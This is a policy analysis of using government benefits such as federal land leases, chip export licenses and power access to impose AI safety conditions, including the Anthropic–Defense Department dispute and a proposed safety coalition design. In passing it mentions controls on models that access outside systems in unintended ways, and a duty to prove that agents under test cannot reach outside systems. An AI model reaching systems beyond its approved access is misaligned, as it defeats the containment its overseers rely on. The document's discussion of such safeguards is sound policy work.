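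Suppose a developer must spend $2 billion on a secure facility before it receives the first of four parts worth $1 billion each, and has no other costs. An election follows the first part, and the new administration may cancel the other three. If p is the chance of cancellation, the developer expects to receive, in billions of dollars:

1 + 3 × (1 − p)

This is more than $2 billion only if p is below two-thirds. If p is higher, the developer won't build the facility just to get the government's help.

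A developer that already wanted most of the facility to protect its own business would build it even if cancellation were nearly certain. The risk of cancellation therefore most strongly discourages measures that a developer would take only for a reward. Conditions are most needed for these measures, which probably include many safety measures.

Delivering everything at the start would remove this risk, but the developer could then stop complying. A compromise would be to deliver half the help as soon as the secure facility passes inspection, and the rest in yearly installments. The developer would recover its largest expense early and still have something to lose later. With the model's yearly compliance cost, penalty and 50% chance of detection, four year-end installments of $500 million each would be just enough to make the developer comply every year.

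Congress could make the promise harder to cancel by putting it in a statute. But Intel's award rested on both a statute and a signed contract, and the administration still withheld the money until Intel gave it shares.

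## Conditions on benefits compared with direct regulation

Conditions on a benefit bind only the companies that want it. A legislature can instead pass a law that binds every company within its scope, including one that buys its own land and generates its own power. For example, Meta refused in 2025 to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but it still has to obey the EU law that the code helps companies follow.

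| | Condition on a benefit | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Companies that accept the offer, often only for one site or shipment | Every developer above a threshold |
| Speed | Months, if the agency already has the power | Often years |
| Legal basis | Existing powers over licenses, land or contracts | New legislation |
| Enforcement | Withholding or ending the benefit | Fines and court orders |
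| Durability | Until the agreement ends or officials change the policy | Until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Cost to the public | The value of the benefit, plus inspections | Enforcement, plus compliance costs that companies pass on to customers |

Conditions on benefits are not always faster to put in place than direct regulation. California's frontier AI law took about nine months from introduction to signature in 2025, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The Energy Department's first data center leases have taken longer.

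### Laws that already bind frontier developers

| Law | Main duties | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits | Audits from 2028 |
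| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write their own safety frameworks, explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. The state doesn't set a required level of security or a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

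The EU's rules apply to models sold in Europe, wherever the company trained them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

State AI laws may not last either. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### What a condition could add for a developer under these laws

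A lease that required a large developer to publish a safety framework would add almost nothing, since California already requires one. A condition would be more useful if it required something the law doesn't, such as specific protections for model weights, access for government testers before release, or inspections of the data center. It could also bind the data center operator, which laws like California's mostly don't cover because they regulate developers.

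A condition could also carry a larger penalty than a regulation. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. The 1-gigawatt campus in the earlier example, which earns $10 billion a year after running costs, would make that much in about 53 minutes. Losing the campus, even for six months, would cost the developer far more. The EU can already impose a comparable penalty, since its fines for these models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. For a small breach such as a late report, though, a modest fine is a more believable threat than the loss of a campus.

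### Constitutional limits on conditions

The government does not have to lease land to anyone, but there are limits on the conditions it can attach to a lease. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, it may not deny a benefit because someone exercised a constitutional right, even if that person had no right to the benefit. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a Texas college teacher who said he had lost his job for criticizing the college's regents.

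The outcome of the speech cases depends mostly on whether the condition reaches speech outside the funded program. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government forbid abortion counseling within a family planning program it funded. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement controlled what the groups said outside the program as well as what they did with the money.

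A separate line of cases protects landowners who need building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The agency was mainly concerned that the new house would block the view from the road, and the Court found that public access along the beach would not address that problem. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that a demand must be roughly proportional to the harm the project would cause. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money.

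A county would have trouble meeting these tests if it demanded a payment for AI safety research in return for a building permit, because a data center's noise and traffic have no evident connection to what its tenant's models can do.

### Whether an agency has the power to set the condition

An agency also needs authority from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that federal agencies would need new legislation to require every developer to get approval before releasing a model. They expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency must point to clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance.

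Conditions are easier to attach to federal land. The law on leasing military land lets the secretary set terms that he or she believes will promote national defense or the public interest, and the Energy Department has similar authority over some of its land. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has broad discretion over licenses for chip exports, although lawyers dispute whether that discretion covers remote access to chips.

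The government faces stricter limits when it charges for export licenses. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied the constitutional ban on export taxes to a harbor charge based on the value of the cargo. The charge did not qualify as a lawful fee for a service because it did not match how much exporters used the harbors. A 25% share of chip sales looks even less like such a fee. The government partly avoids these limits by collecting its share of H200 sales as an import tariff.

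Under these limits, BIS can still require guards or model tests. The limits push it toward conditions on conduct, which a safety policy needs. But the limits are hard to enforce, because a company that has gained access to a market by agreeing to BIS's terms has little reason to sue.

### Testing before deployment as a lease term

Suppose an Energy Department lease required that, before deploying a frontier model it trained or runs at the site, a developer give the Commerce Department 30 days to test the model for dangerous abilities.

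The department could probably justify the term as serving national security. The building-permit cases probably wouldn't apply, since the developer would be renting federal land rather than asking to build on its own land. A developer might still object that testing exposes its trade secrets, which the law treats as property. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require data from a pesticide maker that knew the terms and received permission to sell its product in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers because selling raisins is not a special government benefit, but a lease on federal land clearly is one.

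Free speech is the less certain issue, because courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. In the 1990s, after the government required a license to export a researcher's encryption software, a federal court ruled that the software was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. They also expect courts to accept rules requiring approval before release, as long as companies have adequate procedural protections.

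For that reason, the 30-day limit makes the lease term easier to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a court. A term that let officials delay a model indefinitely, or block it because they disliked its political answers, would be much harder to defend.

Limiting the clause to models at the site also helps in court, because the government would not be controlling the developer's other work. But the developer could easily avoid the clause by training and running its most dangerous model somewhere else. The version of the clause that is easiest to defend in court therefore covers the least, while a law could cover every model wherever the developer keeps it.

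### Conditions as a first step

Conditions may still be worth having when Congress won't act. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered agencies to include a ban on racial discrimination in defense contracts, 23 years before Congress banned it for most large private employers. A condition on federal land could give inspectors experience before a law exists. Companies that accepted it would also have a reason to support a law that imposed the same costs on their competitors.

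The same history shows how easily a president can remove a condition. President Johnson issued a stronger order on federal contractors in 1965. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, the day after he took office, but the 1964 law is still in force.

Critics worry more about favoritism. Officials can negotiate a license or lease privately and give each company different terms, whereas legislators debate a bill in public and apply the same text to everyone. The export control statute also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that usually requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts review their decisions. A company that BIS turns down therefore has few ways to find out whether a rival got better terms. For example, BIS left Anthropic off its July 2026 list of approved companies in the UAE while Anthropic was suing the Defense Department.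 No public evidence connects the two, but BIS didn't explain its choices, so outsiders can't rule out a connection.

Published terms, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, though they would slow the process somewhat. With these protections, a condition is a reasonable first step if it requires particular locks, logs and tests rather than depending on whether officials trust a company.

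### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The benefit in this dispute was a government contract rather than chips, power or land, but officials used it against a developer's own safety limits. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor see how the department used Claude.

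In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

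Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3.

A developer that turns down an ordinary offer keeps its outside option, the O in the earlier formula. But Anthropic estimated that these measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract. On that estimate, refusing would have left it much worse off than if it had never sold to the department. A court order suspended the measures in March, before their full effect was clear.

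Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes, and it won one case and lost the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the 2–1 ruling against the company.

| Issue | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
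| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, because it trains restrictions into Claude |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterward was enough |

The evidence of retaliation in the California case is substantial. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the ban. Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the main risk assessment, although the department's rules assigned that assessment to its intelligence under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later stopped relying on that claim. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

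The appeals court gave more weight to the longer history. The department had done business with Anthropic for years while the company publicly advocated for AI safety, and acted against it only after the company refused the contract term. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions," but they held that the statute depends on what a company does, not why.

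The two courts disagree about whether Anthropic's public statements caused the ban. On either account, though, the government used its leverage to make a developer give up restrictions it had adopted for safety.

The department's supporters reply that an elected government should decide how to use its weapons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, and nobody disputed its right to do so. When Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Her August ruling treated ending a contract as an ordinary contractual power, but treated ordering other companies to avoid Anthropic as an exercise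 of the government's power over the public.

Under the appeals ruling, one agency could punish a developer for a safeguard that another agency rewards. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a lease might well require them to do so. The ruling allows the Defense Department to treat such a restriction as a possible manipulation of the product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

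The ban covers Defense Department work, including work by contractors, but not work for the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

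## Proposals to reward security commitments or membership of a safety coalition

Several groups have proposed conditions the government should attach to chips, power or land. The most developed proposal came in early 2025 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which urged the government to create "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts with federal help. In return, the companies would have to protect their models against the most capable foreign hackers.

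### Special Compute Zones

A 5-gigawatt cluster would have been about 50 times larger than any AI cluster operating when the Institute for Progress wrote. By November 2026 it would have been only about five times larger than the biggest site. The government would choose places where construction could go quickly, such as federal land or the sites of coal plants due to close. It would then help in four ways:

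- appoint a "czar" to coordinate the agencies involved
- use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to move data centers' orders for turbines and transformers ahead of others
- lend money for new kinds of power plants
- shorten environmental reviews

In exchange, the builders, operators and users of the data centers would have to secure their staff, hardware, networks and supply chains. Because the rules would cover users, they would also reach a developer that only rents its computing power. In comments on the AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) named existing standards that the government could require, including FedRAMP High, but conceded that they would not stop the most sophisticated attackers. Intelligence agencies would therefore help directly. According to Tim Fist's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, they would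 advise companies on the threat of theft and sabotage, screen staff, track shipments and test defenses by trying to break in.

Fist's case for linking help to security, as with Biden's order, is that competition makes developers spend too little on it, though the public bears much of the harm when a foreign government steals a model. Take two developers, with invented numbers. Strong security costs each of them $1 billion. If only one pays for it, its releases slip and it loses $2 billion of business to the other. Each developer then faces these results:

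| | The other secures its models | The other does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secures its models | −$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Does not | +$2 billion | $0 |

Each developer is $3 billion better off without the security, whatever the other does, so neither pays for it. Federal help worth more than $3 billion to each would lead both to pay for it. A law requiring both to have the security would cost each only $1 billion, because neither could gain an advantage by going without it. A reward therefore has to be worth considerably more than the security costs. These figures exclude a developer's own losses when someone steals its model, which would lower the reward it needs.

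The government adopted most of the help that the Institute for Progress wanted and little of what it would have asked in return:

| Proposal | What the government did |
| --- | --- |
| Find federal sites | The Energy Department chose four in July 2025 and announced a project at Portsmouth in 2026 |
| Allow natural gas | Trump dropped Biden's clean-power requirement |
| Shorten environmental reviews | Trump's July 2025 order did so, and freed much federal financing from review |
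| Appoint a data center czar | The July order created no such post |
| Use the Defense Production Act for equipment | The July order did not |
| Require strong security in return | The July order set no standard, and the Oak Ridge terms mostly concern foreign influence |

Portsmouth, at 10 gigawatts, is the only federal project large enough to count as a Special Compute Zone.

On the same day as the data center order, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. He set no comparable condition for using federal land.

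### Rewards for safer chips, or no conditions at all

Tao Burga, also of the Institute for Progress, would reward chipmakers for building safer chips. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, he warns that smugglers could exploit the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, because a shell company costs only a few thousand dollars to set up. He would cut the yearly limit from about 1,700 chips to 200 for companies in countries where diversion is likely, unless the chips had a "High Security" certificate. Someone who wanted 17,000 uncertified chips would then need 85 shell companies instead of 10.

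BIS would certify each chip model once. The chipmaker would have to show either that it could regularly verify the chips' location or that the chips would become much less useful in the wrong place. It would also have to show that removing these features would be costly, and it would have to report any sign of tampering immediately. BIS could revoke the certificate. China and Russia would remain off limits, because a determined government might defeat the protections.

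Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. The major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. His chip proposal also sets a condition that engineers can test. In November 2026, BIS instead exempted American-owned data centers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all on Burga's list of risky destinations. Under his plan, a Malaysian company could qualify for more chips by buying certified ones. But developers can still use certified chips in approved countries to train dangerous models.

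Anthropic asked for help with energy and permits without proposing any conditions on developers' models. Its report *Build AI in America* (2025), published two days before Trump's data center order, estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The company wanted the government to lease federal land, start environmental reviews before choosing sites, and help utilities cut grid connection times from 4–6 years to 2–3. As a last resort, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect sites vital to national security.

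Anthropic wanted developers, not households, to pay for new transmission lines, but it did not offer to accept government testing or strengthen protection of model weights in return for government help. The omission is weak evidence of what it would have accepted, since a company has little reason to volunteer for conditions that its competitors might avoid.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, would set far stricter terms. It would prefer that Congress ban data centers on public land. Failing that, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for publicly owned data centers, with the computing power reserved for public research and closed to military work. The sites would run on renewable power around the clock, without gas or nuclear energy, and local governments would be compensated for lost taxes.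 A frontier developer would almost certainly refuse these terms, since it could neither own the data center nor use it for its own business.

AI Now Institute's enforcement ideas would fit a safety condition better. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes that companies automatically repay federal support in proportion to any breach. Inspectors would rely on independent data rather than a company's own word. Repeat offenders would lose their support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more. Every project would also have to name its end users and parent companies, so that a developer couldn't hide behind a landlord or a new subsidiary.

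### Club goods and climate clubs

None of these proposals would reward a developer for joining a safety coalition, a group of developers that accept common safety and security commitments. The economics of clubs helps explain when such a reward could work. A club good is a benefit that members can deny to outsiders and that one member can use without leaving less for the rest. An uncrowded private swimming pool is an example.

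The economist William Nordhaus applied this idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each country prefers to let others make the cuts. In Nordhaus's proposal, members of a climate club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He modeled 15 regions and found that, without a penalty for outsiders, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable. A small tariff could produce a large and stable club, but keeping countries in it became harder as the required carbon price rose.

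AI developers face a similar problem when they delay a release to test or secure a model, because they bear the burden of the delay while everyone shares the benefit. Denying chips or sites to developers outside the coalition could serve as the penalty, and stricter rules would need a larger penalty.

But chips, power and land are poor club goods, because whatever one member gets is unavailable to the others. Each member's reward would shrink as the coalition grew. If the government could speed up 3 gigawatts of grid connections, three members would get 1 gigawatt each, and six would get half a gigawatt each. In a climate club, the penalty for staying out grows as members join, because outsiders pay the tariff in every member's market.

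Security help from intelligence agencies is much closer to a club good. A warning about a foreign hacking group is useful to ten developers at once, and no private company can fully replace this help. The Institute for Progress wanted the government to provide it so that companies could meet their obligations, but it could also be part of the reward for joining a coalition.

Developers would have trouble running such a coalition themselves, because they could be violating antitrust law if several of them persuaded Nvidia not to sell chips to a competitor outside it. A government agency would be better placed to decide who receives the benefits.

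### What the companies agreed to in 2026

American developers moved toward common commitments in September 2026, after that summer's hacking incidents. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right," without making any specific commitment for his company. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in evaluators that autumn, but on different terms.

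On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight:

- controls on dangerous abilities and on models that access outside systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks those controls
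- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. It does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so companies could comply whether they hired strict or lenient auditors.

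Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore leaves out two of the companies that own the most AI computing capacity.

No known license, lease or grid connection depends on signing. BIS's list of American companies that can import chips into the UAE without a license hardly matches the list of signatories:

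| | Signed the accord | Did not sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the UAE list | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Not on the UAE list | Anthropic, Nvidia | Most other companies |

BIS wrote its list before the accord existed, but it also kept the arrangement when it revised its chip rules in November.

Pre-release access to advanced models, which the government had already requested, could become a condition of membership. An order Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers for a month of such access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

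### One possible design

A coalition could turn these voluntary commitments into conditions for government benefits. In the version below, all amounts and time limits are illustrative.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would publish the rules and certify members. It would assign auditors and pay them from members' fees, so that no developer could pick a lenient auditor. Existing members would have no vote on newcomers, who might be their competitors.

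Members would adopt specific protections for their model weights and give the government 30 days to test each frontier model before release. They would accept outside evaluators on published terms and prove that agents under test can't reach outside systems without approval. These duties would apply to all of a company's frontier models, wherever it kept them. In return, members would get three benefits:

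| Benefit | Who provides it | Private alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff screening, warnings about hackers and practice break-ins | Intelligence agencies | Weak |
| Chip shipments to approved countries without individual licenses | BIS | None for the best chips |
| First choice of federal sites and faster federal permits | Energy and Defense Departments, permitting agencies | Good for land, weaker for permits |

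Members would not move ahead in the grid queue, since utilities generally have to treat similar customers equally.

Data center operators could use the benefits only for capacity they rent to members. Otherwise, a developer could stay outside the coalition and rent from an operator that had received chips on members' behalf. Chinese companies have used a similar gap, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described as a "path of least resistance."

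A French developer that wanted to join would submit its security plans and a list of everyone who could access its weights. The auditor would have 90 days to inspect the company, and the center would have to explain any refusal in writing. If the company passed, it would receive security help immediately and permission to import enough chips for one year. It would become a full member once it had put a model through the government's tests. Fees would rise with revenue so that smaller companies could afford to join.

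A member would lose part of a deposit for a late report or other minor breach. If a member failed an audit, BIS would hold its next chip shipment until the member fixed the problem. A member that hid an incident or skipped the testing period would lose all undelivered benefits for a year, and a second offense would end its membership. Independent findings would trigger the penalties automatically, as AI Now suggests. The penalties would not include shutting down data centers already in operation, because few companies would believe that threat.

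Access should depend on certified conduct rather than on joining a private association or endorsing a statement about AI risk. Courts could strike down a requirement to endorse such a statement for the same reason that the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring US AIDS groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal funding.

### How the design would hold up

The main weakness is that a developer may do just as well by not joining. Membership would cover all of a developer's frontier models, so it would cost the largest companies the most. In the earlier example, conditions that cut income from 5 gigawatts of computing by 10% for a year cost $5 billion. At the same rental price, avoiding a six-month wait for chip licenses on a 1-gigawatt campus abroad is also worth about $5 billion. A developer planning one such campus would roughly break even by joining, while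 one planning two would have a clear reason to join. A company that builds only in the United States would gain mainly the security help and faster permits.

The government has also exempted leading American companies from chip licenses in the UAE and parts of Southeast Asia, so certification would offer them little abroad unless BIS first withdrew those exemptions and restored them only for members. Anthropic would have more to gain in the UAE, because it is not among the exempt companies there.

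Inspectors could check most of the duties with existing methods. The 30 days of testing would be harder to turn into a useful condition, because the rules would have to specify which results block a release. The center could start by requiring members to publish serious findings and explain why they released the model anyway.

Yearly chip approvals would preserve leverage over members that keep building abroad, and security help would remain valuable as long as hackers kept improving. Sites and permits would stop providing leverage once a campus was running. Leverage over foreign developers could also weaken if Chinese chips improved. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

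### How to tell a safety reward from industrial policy

A government could use the same design to help its favorite companies. To help detect this, observers could ask whether a safe foreign company would qualify, and whether the government would refuse its own leading company if that company were unsafe.

| Measure | Would a safe foreign company qualify? | Would an unsafe American leader lose access? |
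| --- | --- | --- |
| Data center program of October 2024 | Yes, if the host government cooperated | For poor site security, but not for unsafe models |
| Biden's order on federal sites | Unclear, since officials could exclude foreign investors | For poor security, but the order set no penalty for a bad test result |
| Oak Ridge lease terms | No | Not for unsafe models |
| UAE list of July 2026 | Only G42 and Core42, for 270 days | No |
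| Exemption for five countries, November 2026 | No | Not for unsafe models |
| Burga's chip certificate | Yes, if it bought certified chips | Nvidia would face the lower limit on uncertified chips |

A rule that excludes foreign companies may still be reasonable, because a government can have good reason to distrust a company that a rival state can coerce. The rule is more suspect if no security measure the company takes could make it eligible.

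Whether the government would refuse a leading domestic company is a more revealing question, because the government would lose something by refusing. The Defense Department cut off Anthropic in 2026, but only after the company refused to drop two of its own safety limits.

### Whether one instrument can serve both aims

Supporters of location verification for chips think it can help both security and exports, as Burga told Semiconductor Engineering in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese chips and wider sales that allow smuggling. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* also recommends promoting American AI abroad alongside export controls.

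The Institute for Progress wants the American AI Exports Program to set basic security requirements for packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of computing power. It also wants the packages to help buyers evaluate AI for themselves, which could build trust in American products and help sell them.

These proposals work best when security costs the seller little. The AI Diffusion Rule was a harder case because it limited sales. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a compromise between control, promotion and leverage (using chips to persuade other governments to adopt American standards and protections). BIS abandoned the rule before enforcing it.

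The H200 policy is stronger evidence that the industrial aim takes priority when the two conflict. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the policy would let China buy the equivalent of 900,000 H200s, a limit that would at first grow by 150,000 each quarter. It cites an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 chips of that generation a year. The initial limit would therefore equal roughly one and a half to four years of Chinese production. Actual sales may have been much smaller.

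However, the government does not always put its industrial aim first. BIS issued the November 2026 rule on remote access after the Megaspeed scandal, even though data center operators and American chip sellers could both lose business because of it. This suggests that the government will give up some sales to keep computing power from China. It has not yet shown that it would do the same to make American developers test their models or protect the models' weights.
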